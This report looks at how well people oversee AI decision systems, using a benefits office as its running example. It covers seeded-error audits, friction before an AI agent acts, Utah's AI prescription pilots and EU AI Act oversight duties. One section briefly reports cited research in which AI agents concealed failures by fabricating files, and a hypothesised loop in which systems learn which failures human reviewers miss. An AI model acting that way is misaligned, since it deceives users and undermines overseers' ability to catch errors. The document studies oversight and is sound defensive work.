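Critics argue that when a person checks an AI system that is more accurate than they are, the person adds noise. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* sets out this argument for medicine, where doctors often reject correct suggestions because they prefer their own first impression. The worked example supports the argument, since an officer with a d-prime of 1.3 who overrides 3.3 percent of correct recommendations lowers the accuracy of a system that is right 98 percent of the time.

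An officer who would get 80 percent of claims right alone can still improve a system that gets 98 percent right, because the officer needs to be right only on the claims they override. This works only if they intervene just when they have information the system lacks, for instance because the claimant's doctor has just phoned. The best judges in the bail study seem to have done this. Most of their colleagues tried and failed, so an office should not assume that its officers will succeed.

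Oversight may also be worth having as insurance against days when the AI system fails. Suppose the system is right on 95 percent of claims on a normal day, and the officers' mistaken overrides reduce that to 94 percent. On a bad day the system is right on only 50 percent, and the officers raise that to 70 percent. Because they lose one percentage point on a normal day and gain 20 on a bad one, they improve overall accuracy if more than about one day in 21 is bad, which would be a lot for most systems. Oversight looks more worthwhile if errors on bad days do more harm, or if the officers quickly report that the system has failed, though most people in the heart-sound experiment would not have done so.

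Checking a small random sample of claims each day takes less work and can also guard against a collapse of that kind. If a reviewer checks 20 random claims a day and the system's error rate jumps from 10 to 40 percent, the reviewer should find about eight errors instead of two. An alarm triggered by six or more errors would catch the jump on the same day about 87 percent of the time, and would go off on about 1 percent of normal days. This doesn't protect claimants whose cases went wrong before the alarm, and it works only if reviewers can recognise errors without the system's help.

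Some reasons for keeping a person involved in decisions have nothing to do with accuracy. For example, a person can explain a decision to a claimant and reopen it. But officers need time, information and authority to do this, so these reasons don't justify asking an officer to quickly approve 1,000 recommendations and calling that a safety check.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which someone has a few minutes to judge a finished output. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, published in June 2026, 17 experienced software developers described how they oversee AI agents in their daily work. They steered the agents before a run, sometimes watched them work, and reviewed the results.

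Most experiments test only how well people review an AI's output. In real work, a developer can also prevent an error by forbidding the agent to delete certain files, or make errors easier to spot by splitting a large job into small pieces. The experiments may therefore underestimate what a well-organised person can do. But the developers rarely watched their agents at work, and those who caught an agent going wrong often found that correcting it didn't help and they had to stop it and start again.

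They also took shortcuts when reviewing. Many treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, or skimmed the output for anything odd. Some trusted the agent most when they knew least about the subject. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month before, and said the lines "looked legit". Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. That is risky, because in the silent-defect experiment all 43 of the defects that people failed to fix had passed the automatic check.

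The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. How much people read also depends on the stakes. One developer approved every line of code that others would rely on, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. A low-stakes experiment may therefore make people look more careless than they would be at work, a point that one programmer in the silent-defect study also made.

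The interviews have their own weaknesses. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and all 17 described their own habits. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when the developers mostly gave agents small tasks. Longer tasks give agents more chances to go wrong and leave developers more to review at the end.

Errors are also far more common in experiments than they are likely to be in routine work. The AI system gave the wrong answer for half of the heart sounds, and the agent's code was wrong in four of every six programming tasks. In the benefits office, the AI system might be wrong on 20 claims in 1,000. People who see an error every few minutes have good reason to stay alert, but an officer may go a whole day without seeing one. Hit rates are therefore probably higher in the laboratory than in routine work, at least where the people and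 the evidence are similar.

An office can get a better estimate by planting errors in its officers' normal queues at a realistic rate, but this is slow. At two planted errors per 100 claims, it would need 5,000 claims to plant 100 errors, and the hit rate would still be uncertain by up to 10 percentage points either way.

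## Which changes to the workflow strengthen these capacities?

An office whose officers miss most seeded errors can change its workflow in several ways. Researchers have tested some of these changes in trials, while others are recommendations supported only by indirect evidence.

| Change | Capacities it should support | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer judges before seeing the recommendation | Choosing, remembering | Tested, with mixed results | Time on every claim, and people dislike it |
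| The AI system argues for both options | Understanding, choosing | Tested in a small experiment with exam questions | More to read |
| Extra steps before consequential actions | Refusing | Some reported benefit, but mostly a proposal for AI agents | Delay, and fatigue if there are too many |
| Seeded errors with feedback | Understanding, refusing | Proposed, with indirect evidence of a gain that may fade | Staff may feel watched |
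| Training on the system's known mistakes | Understanding | Proposed, with indirect evidence | Training time |
| Periods without the AI system | Remembering | Proposed, with mixed indirect evidence | Slower work and possibly more errors |
| Fewer claims per officer | Understanding, refusing | Indirect, apart from a large trial of a related scheme | More staff, or claims that nobody reads |

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

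Asking for the officer's decision first is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick acceptance so that people have to think. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested it on AI advice in 2021. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), withholding information or making people commit to an answer first reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

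Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* also describes a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias from the AI system's recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Judging first didn't help in the heart-sound experiment either. The type of task may explain some of the disagreement, since *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support. An office should therefore run its own trial before asking every officer to judge first.

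Even if judging first doesn't make decisions more accurate, it provides a record of the officer's initial view that the office needs to calculate a refusal rate and check source memory. The AI system should not see that record before making its recommendation. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found that a doctor's view can make an AI system's advice better or worse. If the system repeats an officer's mistake, the officer could take this for an independent second opinion.

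A more thorough version never shows the officer the recommendation. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, 2026) tested a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. On 10 datasets, including medical diagnosis and spotting misinformation, this beat the usual practice of always showing people the AI's advice. Berger's explanation is that people can't tell good advice from bad well enough, so it is better not to ask them to.

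The procedure may make more errors than a very accurate AI system would alone, though. Suppose officers working alone are right on 85 percent of claims, the AI system is right on 95 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. The first officer and the system agree on 815 of 1,000 claims, and seven or eight of those answers are wrong. A second officer decides the other 185 and gets about 28 wrong. That leaves about 35 errors, compared with 50 for the system alone. But if the system is right on 98 percent of claims, the procedure leaves about 28 errors, compared with 20 for the system alone.

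Real mistakes also often share a cause. If the specialist's letter never reached the file, both officers and the AI system will lack it. And the office saves no time on the first reading, because somebody has to decide all 1,000 claims unaided.

### Arguments for both options

In the coin-flip trial, the AI agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. An office could require its system to give the best arguments for and against granting each claim. The officer would then have arguments to weigh, even when they had no view of their own.

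The most direct evidence for showing people arguments on both sides comes from the exam-question experiment by Palod and colleagues, where such arguments seemed to make people accept fewer wrong answers. But every question in that experiment had a right answer, so it didn't test whether two-sided arguments also protect choices between defensible options. Researchers could test this by repeating the coin-flip trial with an AI agent that argues for both options and checking whether the flip rate falls.

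The AI system should present the best case for each option without trying to make it as persuasive as possible. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI system's prediction (30 percent) did better than the system itself. The share was similar with neutral explanations but lower with explanations written to persuade. This was an exploratory analysis, and each explanation argued for only one side, so it is weak evidence about two-sided arguments. Even so, a system that argues both sides still favors denial if it writes that case more vividly than the case for granting.

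The two-sided format also risks false balance. A language model can produce a plausible argument for denying a claim that plainly qualifies, and some officers will wrongly deny the claim as a result. The office could limit the format to claims on which experienced officers tend to disagree.

### Friction at consequential steps

An AI agent that gathers records, drafts a letter and sends it gives the officer few chances to refuse. Mitchell and colleagues recommend "action gating", in which the agent must stop for explicit verification before it does something consequential. When it stops, the agent might also offer alternatives instead of a single action to accept or reject. The office would define in advance what the agent may do alone, so that the agent interrupts the officer only for actions that need judgement.

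Michael Schrage at MIT proposes a related change, "Reflective Escrow", in which the workflow holds an AI agent's proposed decision and reasoning for someone to examine before the agent acts. At the benefits office, denial letters could wait until the next morning. Claimants would hear a day later, but officers would have that day to stop a letter. Schrage's proposal is theoretical, but the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy also mentions research by Renee Gosline which found that well-placed friction improves outcomes with little loss of efficiency. It describes other research which found that the most efficient arrangement was to group an agent's tasks together, with human input at the start and the end. That arrangement is fine for drafting a letter, but if the agent also sends the letter, human input at the end comes too late to stop it.

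Friction can take different forms, and an office should find out which one helps. Many AI writing tools let people accept all suggestions at once. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes an experiment in which students had to decide on each suggestion separately, and 65 of them also had to write a brief justification for each decision. This design separates the effect of slowing down from the effect of giving reasons, which takes much longer.

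Sometimes it is better to make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. For the back-injury claim, a link that opens the medical file at the last dated letter may help more than a box where the officer confirms that they have considered the evidence.

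### Seeded errors and training on mistakes

An office can use seeded errors to teach as well as to measure. If an officer approves a planted wrong denial, the screen can immediately show what they missed and where it was. Mitchell and colleagues call such errors "canaries", and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

They recommend this without testing it. The silent-defect experiment gives some indirect support, since programmers caught more defects after seeing their results. But the vigilance that followed a visible failure may have faded after a single correct task. If officers react similarly, one training session a year won't achieve much, and the office will have to keep planting errors.

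The effects of training on cases where the AI system is known to be wrong might last longer, because this training teaches people where to look. An officer who has worked through ten claims with unread scans knows to check for scans. Skitka's simulated flights showed that a general warning that the system can fail is not enough. The training must also include claims the system got right, or officers will learn to override everything. Training on last year's mistakes may not help with new ones, so the office should keep some kinds of error out of the training and plant them later to test whether officers catch them.

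### Work without the AI system, and fewer claims

Regular unaided work should keep officers able to decide alone. Mitchell and colleagues propose exercises without AI and rotation between assisted and unassisted versions of a task. The evidence on skill loss is mixed, so we don't know how much loss there is to prevent. Alternating may also not be enough, since doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study alternated and their unaided detection rate still fell.

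Practising on live claims may lead to wrong decisions for some claimants. If officers are right on 85 percent of claims alone and 90 percent with the system, deciding 50 of every 1,000 claims without it would add two or three errors. The office could use closed claims instead, which would harm nobody, but 50 claims at 15 minutes each would take 12.5 hours of staff time.

Giving each officer fewer claims is the most obvious remedy for a 30-second review, and probably the most expensive. Extra minutes help only if officers use them to look at new evidence. An office that can't hire may have to let some claims through unread. Giving low-risk cases less attention worked well in the Swedish breast-screening trial, but somebody still read those images. If a benefits office skips the claims its system marks as simple, it should have officers read a random sample of them, because the system may be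 worst at judging which claims are simple.

### Does overseeing AI agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues support these remedies because they believe current AI agents damage the abilities oversight depends on. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that someone using an AI agent has to pursue their own goal while judging the safety of each step, and the agent produces more material than anyone can read. People get tired of approving steps and stop paying attention. They also lose skills through disuse, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators.

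Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often train and evaluate AI systems on people's approval. A tired person approves a fluent plan without much thought, and the company counts this as a success. Training then favours confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careful checking even less likely. In the worst case, a system learns which failures people tend to miss. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which AI agents concealed failures from their users, for example by fabricating files.

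The evidence supports some of this argument. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The evidence for lasting damage is weaker, since the colonoscopy results conflict. One of the studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite measured brain activity in people writing essays with ChatGPT, who weren't overseeing anything. To show that oversight itself causes lasting damage, researchers would have to compare people who oversee an AI system for months with similar people who do the work themselves. The feedback loop is a plausible hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility.

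They consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for people to judge, whereas an AI agent takes actions that people are supposed to authorise while the plan is still unfolding. This difference makes adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. They partly agree with another objection, that better tools would solve the problem, but point out that no screen design can fix a shift that is too long.

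Some of Mitchell and colleagues' proposals rely on monitoring the overseer. A system could raise an alarm if an officer's reviews get shorter while their approval rate stays the same, or, in an idea of Mitchell and colleagues' own, if the officer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. Both signals are ambiguous, since an experienced officer may be faster for good reasons. They also acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, that employers could reuse the data for appraisals, and that people may change their behavior to satisfy the measure.

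Breaks, rotation and planted errors have the advantage of not depending on the officer's judgement at the time. Tired people are bad at noticing when they are too tired to judge a claim.

### Making oversight a job people can do well

Oversight can also fail because it is an unpleasant job. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which 12 people with grading experience checked an AI system's marks on students' tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most began by regrading every answer, then realised they couldn't finish. Some felt useless, bored or frustrated.

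The kind of error people looked for affected how they felt about the task. One participant looked for undeserved full marks and felt guilty about taking points away. Another looked for students the AI system might wrongly fail, and enjoyed the task more than the rest of the group did. Benefits officers might similarly prefer looking for wrongful denials to looking for wrongful grants. An office could use that preference to motivate them, as long as it checks grants another way.

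The participants wanted to know exactly what their job was, to understand the system's strengths and weaknesses, to contribute something that mattered, and to talk to other people doing the same work. They then made paper mock-ups of a better screen. Two groups left out the accept-or-reject choice for each test so that nobody would feel obliged to regrade every test. One group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange or funny answers with colleagues.

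Some of these ideas could weaken oversight. Without a decision on each case, nobody can later tell whether a person looked at it. Several groups wanted the AI system's confidence scores, and one participant would have started with the least certain marks, but that order leaves the system's confident mistakes until last. Two groups gave the AI a friendly character, such as a dancing penguin, and Faas and colleagues warn that human-like interaction may increase bias. The workshops show what a small group of young academics and students disliked about the job, but they didn't test whether any of the mock-ups would help people find more errors.

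### Utah's acne prescriptions

Some organisations begin with close human review and loosen it as the AI system proves reliable. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health, a digital health start-up, began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system writes initial prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that the pilot has three stages of physician review. The details below come from ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

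| Stage | What physicians do | What a physician can still do for a given patient |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients, at least four weeks | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it | Understand the case, choose another treatment and refuse the AI system's |
| Up to 500 patients, at least eight weeks | The AI system prescribes, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Understand the case and revise the treatment, but not refuse it in time |
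| After that | A physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation | Revise the treatment if the case is in the sample or somebody reports a problem |

Losing the power to refuse matters less here than it would for benefits, because acne creams are low-risk and a patient can usually stop using one. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients have weekly check-ins and that the system passes cases to clinicians if the treatment isn't working or the patient needs anything other than a topical medicine.

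None of the stages requires physicians to practise prescribing unaided, so whether they keep that skill depends on their other work. Some accountability remains. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring its activities and forbids it to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs. Patients can also message a physician at any time. But in the last stage that physician may never have seen the case, and can only reconstruct afterwards why the system chose the treatment.

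To move to the next stage, Nolla must get the state's written approval and reach targets that include 95 percent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. Meeting these two targets would still leave the true rates uncertain. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from about 89 to 98 percent. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. Even with no such events among 500 patients, it could be as high as 0.6 percent. Nolla tested the system on more than 10,000 cases before the launch, which should have caught common mistakes.

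Agreement is also ambiguous, since physicians who approve everything would meet the target most easily. Nolla could have one of the two physicians choose a treatment before seeing the AI system's choice. It could also plant some wrong prescriptions to see whether the physicians stop them.

Utah was more cautious in an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The extra caution is defensible because the pilot covers 191 drugs, including psychiatric medications, as listed in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

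The 10 percent sample in Nolla's last stage is likely to catch common faults but miss rare ones. If the sample is random, its chance of including a faulty prescription rises with the number of faulty prescriptions.

| Faulty prescriptions in a month | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 30 | 96% |

The physician then has to recognise the fault. If they recognise only half of the faulty prescriptions they see, the chance of finding at least one of ten drops from 65 to 40 percent. Slow deterioration is also hard to detect, because a rise in the error rate from 5 to 8 percent adds only about three errors to a sample of 100, which could easily be chance.

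Drawing the same 10 percent every week wouldn't catch any more of the rare faults over a month, but it would reveal a sudden breakdown within days. If an update made half of all prescriptions wrong and Nolla wrote 250 a week, a weekly sample of 25 would contain about 12 bad ones. Neither schedule protects patients outside the sample. A sample of prescriptions also leaves out anyone the system wrongly turned away without escalating their case.

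### When remedies conflict

Remedies that help separately can weaken each other when combined, most often because they compete for the same time. Suppose an officer has 40 hours to review 1,000 claims, or 2.4 minutes each. If recording a first opinion and a reason takes one minute, the officer has only 1.4 minutes left to read the file. They may make more of their own choices but catch fewer errors, because they see less of the evidence and get tired sooner. If the office asks for a first opinion on only 200 claims, average reading time stays at 2.2 minutes. The office should pick some of those claims at random and the rest by their consequences, not by the AI system's confidence.

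Seeded errors can also make decisions worse if managers use the results to appraise staff. An officer who fears missing a planted error will override more often, including when the system is right. The officer in the earlier example catches 30 of 100 wrong recommendations and overrides 30 of 900 right ones. If that officer became more suspicious without getting better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, they might catch 50 of the wrong ones but override about 86 of the right ones. Their score on planted errors would rise from 30 to 50 percent, while the accuracy of their decisions would fall from 90 to about 86 percent. The office should therefore count false alarms as well, and keep both figures out of appraisals.

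Rotation and shared shifts reduce fatigue, but if four officers have handled a claim, none of them may be able to explain the decision to the claimant. An office that rotates its staff can still make one officer answerable for each claim if it gives that officer time to review the others' work.

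## What does the law require, and how would an audit test a workflow?

An office in the European Union will have to do some of this by law. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest oversight rules to "high-risk" AI systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, these include some systems that control access to essential public services. Annex III of the Act lists systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines, so an office can't escape the rules by having an officer sign every decision.

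The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. The benefits office is the deployer, unless it built the system itself.

### The five points of Article 14

Article 14 covers human oversight. A high-risk system must be supplied to the deployer in a form that lets the people overseeing it do five things, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

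| Point | What overseers must be able to do | Closest capacity |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions | Understanding, of the system's general limits |
| (b) | Remain aware that they may rely on its output too readily | Choosing |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Understanding, of a particular recommendation |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Refusing, and partly revising |
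| (e) | Intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt | Refusing, for the system as a whole |

Point (b) is the loosest match, because people can be aware of automation bias without being able to resist it. A warning didn't make professionals more careful in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. An office could therefore satisfy point (b) with a training course and still have officers whose decisions follow the system's bias. Point (d) lets an officer reverse an output, but it doesn't mention reopening a claim months later or how quickly the office must repay the claimant. None of the five points concerns remembering past decisions or keeping the skill to decide alone.

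Article 14 also sets no minimum level of performance for overseers. It requires that they "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do these things, so a provider could point to a working override button without showing that officers ever find an error. A claimant's lawyer could reply that the article also requires a design that people can "effectively" oversee, and that oversight isn't effective if trained officers nearly always miss the system's mistakes. But the article doesn't define "effectively". The only number it sets is for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

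### What other rules add

Article 26 sets out the deployer's own duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the office must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. An officer with 30 seconds per claim arguably lacks that support, although the Act doesn't mention workloads. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that many teams point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

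The office must also monitor the system and suspend it if there is reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. That may be too short for a claimant who appeals in the seventh month. A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), recommends recording what the system proposed and what the person finally did. Those records are enough to calculate an override rate, but not a refusal rate.

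Deployers must tell people when a high-risk system helps to decide about them. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation if such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, they can demand a clear and meaningful account of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 doesn't require the explanation to come from the person who decided, so a colleague who never saw the case could write it.

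The right to contest a decision comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article generally protects people from significant decisions based solely on automated processing. If such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the result. If a national law authorises the automation, as is more likely for benefits decisions, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

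Article 22 may apply even when an office's officers sign every decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, which had produced a score for someone whose loan application a lender then refused. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, and the Court gave no figure for "strongly". We therefore don't know how the Court would treat a public office whose officers approve its own system's recommendations. Still, a claimant's lawyer would look for evidence such as a high flip rate or a low hit rate, which unfortunately gives managers a reason not to measure either.

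### When the rules apply

The GDPR already applies, but most of the AI Act's oversight duties don't yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems like the benefits office's. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which became law in July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, most of which are stand-alone. For systems in products covered by EU product-safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. According to the regulation, the delay resulted from late technical standards and from countries that were slow to set up their supervisory authorities. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and complains that the changes mostly postponed them.

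Systems of a type and model on the market before the new date can remain in use until their design changes significantly. A benefits office probably can't rely on this exception forever, because the Act as adopted in 2024 required systems intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

Article 86 seems to have applied since August 2026, because the regulation postponed three sections of the Act and Article 86 isn't in any of them. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. An office could therefore argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027.

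The July regulation also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems must still be competent.

Official guidance on oversight is still incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) help organisations work out whether a system is high-risk. They aren't binding, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

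Technical standards could be more specific than the law. A provider that follows an officially recognised "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirements. By October 2026 only one such standard had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. A draft on human oversight is further behind. The contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, includes clauses on testing for automation bias, on overload, and on the functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. The public could comment on the draft until 7 October.

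*BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from the British standards body BSI, describes the draft standard as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The standard may therefore improve the officer's screen more than the officer's schedule. A pass mark for oversight, if one is ever set, could well appear in a standard like this, so it matters who writes it and how. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Commission was asked on 27 November to be more open about that process.

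### One test for each capacity

An office can audit its workflow without waiting for a standard. The audit below turns the tests suggested earlier for each capacity into scores between 0 and 1.

| Capacity | Score | Data needed | Who runs the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Share of seeded errors that officers notice | Test claims with known answers, and officers' private views after seeing the recommendation | An auditor outside the officers' management |
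| Choosing | 1 minus the flip rate | Claims on which experienced officers split evenly, with randomised recommendations | The auditor, with a panel of experienced officers |
| Refusing | Share of the noticed errors that officers override | The same private views, and the decisions officers signed | The auditor, who keeps the private views from managers |
| Revising | Share of wrong denials that officers correct within 14 days of decisive new evidence | Closed test claims that receive a late letter | The auditor, with the staff who handle incoming post |
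| Remembering | Share of reasons that officers correctly attribute to themselves or the AI system | Logs of old claims, including officers' first opinions | A reviewer who interviews officers without showing them the file |
| Remaining accountable | Share of sampled denials that officers can justify accurately | Randomly chosen closed denials, with their logs | A claimants' representative, with the auditor checking answers against the log |

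The remembering score doesn't measure skill, so the office should report it together with officers' accuracy when they work without the AI system. The office should also report the false-alarm rate, which none of the six scores includes.

The hit rate is the understanding score multiplied by the refusing score. If officers notice 80 percent of the seeded errors and override 75 percent of those, they correct 60 percent of the total, assuming nobody overrides an error without noticing it.

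Neither the provider nor the officers' managers should choose the errors, because both look better if the errors are easy to find. The provider still has to help with the software. AESIA suggests that providers build in a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and that deployers use it to test and train their staff. In one of its examples, which is similar to the benefits office case, the system proposes an amount of aid that doesn't fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to spot the mistake and enter the right range.

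### How many errors to plant

The number of seeded errors depends on how precisely the office wants to know the hit rate:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected hit rate, d is the acceptable margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. For a hit rate near 50 percent and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1², or 96.04, so the office needs 97 errors. Halving the margin to 5 points raises the number to 385. A hit rate near 50 percent requires the most errors for a given margin. If officers catch about 90 percent, 35 errors are enough for a margin of 10 points.

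The formula treats each error as an independent trial, but one careful officer may catch every error they receive. Suppose 40 officers get three errors each, 120 in total, and results from the same officer have a correlation of 0.1. The 120 errors then provide about as much information as 100 independent ones, which is still enough. If only four officers received all 120 errors, the results would mostly reflect those four officers rather than the whole office.

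Three errors are far too few to judge an individual officer. One who catches half of all errors in the long run will miss three in a row one time in eight. In an office of 40 such officers, about five would miss all three by chance.

The refusing score is less precise than the hit rate because it uses only the errors that officers notice. If they notice 48 of 97 planted errors, the margin of error grows to about 14 points. The office should plant more errors if it especially wants to know whether officers feel able to disagree.

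The office should decide separately, before the audit, how high the hit rate must be. It could start from the harm it will tolerate. If the AI system makes 20 wrong recommendations in 1,000 and the office wants no more than 5 to get through, officers must catch at least 75 percent. For the whole 95 percent confidence interval to be above 75 percent, they would have to catch about 82 of the 97 seeded errors.

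### Protecting claimants from seeded errors

AESIA recommends using the forced error mode only in test environments, because in live use it could cause a real mistake in a claimant's case. However, officers in a test environment know they are being tested and may read more carefully than usual. The results are therefore a reasonable measure of officers' ability to catch errors, but probably overestimate how often they catch them in ordinary work.

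If the office also wants to know how officers normally perform, it can put test claims in their usual queue. The safest test claims are copies of closed claims with names and other identifying details changed, so that nobody's income depends on the result. The office shouldn't deliberately leave a letter out of the summary of a live claim, even if it intends to correct the summary later. The claimant would wait longer for a decision and could lose their income if somebody forgot the correction.

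Each test claim needs a marker that officers can't see and that stops the software from sending a letter or changing a payment. The auditor should test the marker before the audit begins, then check outgoing letters against the list of test claims every day in case it fails. Someone on the audit team should answer the phone number given for each test claimant, because officers who call to check would otherwise disturb a real person or discover the test.

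The office should keep the seeded recommendations out of the AI system's training data and accuracy figures. It also needs to allow for the extra work, since 120 test claims at 15 minutes each take 30 hours of officers' time away from real claims. If the panel finds that an original decision was wrong while choosing closed claims to copy, the office should reopen that claim.

### Why one overall score misleads

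Managers may want to combine the six scores into one. An office that scores 0.9 on five capacities and 0.1 on refusing would average (5 × 0.9 + 0.1) / 6, or 0.77, which sounds respectable. The table compares this invented office with two others.

| | Refusing fails | All scores middling | All scores low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.1 |
| Refusing | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.1 |
| Each of the other four | 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.1 |
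| Average | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.1 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.1 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 9% | 59% | 1% |

The first two offices have the same average, but officers in one override 9 percent of wrong recommendations and officers in the other override 59 percent. Averaging lets a strength in one capacity make up for a weakness in another, but an officer's excellent memory doesn't help a claimant if the officer can't reject the denial. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and so penalises low ones more heavily, would still give the first office 0.62.

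The minimum score shows the problem with refusing, but it can't distinguish the first office, which may only need to drop an approval rule, from the third, which should probably stop using the system. It also tends to be too low, because it selects the capacity whose score chance has lowered most. If the true score for all six capacities were 0.8 and the office ran 97 trials of each, the lowest result would average about 0.75. The scores also don't share a scale, and a 0.6 for source memory is much less alarming than a 0.6 for correcting wrongful denials.

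It is better to report all six scores, each with its margin of error and pass mark. The lowest score can still serve as an alarm. For instance, an office could require a response within a month if any score falls below its pass mark, however good the others are.

### Objections to auditing overseers

One objection is that staff will change how they work because they know they are being tested. Some of this is welcome, since an officer who reads every file in case it is a test will also catch real errors. It becomes a problem if officers learn to recognise the planted errors, or if managers ask for easier ones.

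The office can check whether officers catch natural errors as often as seeded ones. A panel could reread 1,000 ordinary claims without seeing the recommendations or the officers' decisions. If the system was wrong on about 20 of them and officers had corrected only 8, while catching 78 of 97 seeded errors, the gap would be too large to blame on chance. The seeded errors would be too easy to spot, or too easy to recognise as planted. Reading 1,000 files is expensive, so an office might do this every few years and change the kinds of seeded error in between.

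A more serious objection is that monitoring overseers reduces their agency. An audit that measures refusal could make officers less willing to refuse. Monthly discussions of override rates seem to have had that effect at the Allegheny hotline.

The office can limit the damage by giving managers only team results, running the audit for a few weeks a year, and involving officers in its design. It can also test for the effect by announcing the audit to a random half of its teams and comparing the two halves' overrides in ordinary cases. A panel would have to judge whether those overrides were right, because officers could be overriding less either out of fear or because their judgement had improved.

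These precautions don't fully remove the objection. Officers are still being observed, and telling each of them what they missed may help them improve, but it requires someone to keep individual results. The office shouldn't solve this by buying software that scores each officer's vigilance. The AI Act's high-risk list includes AI systems for monitoring and evaluating workers, so that software could also require human oversight.

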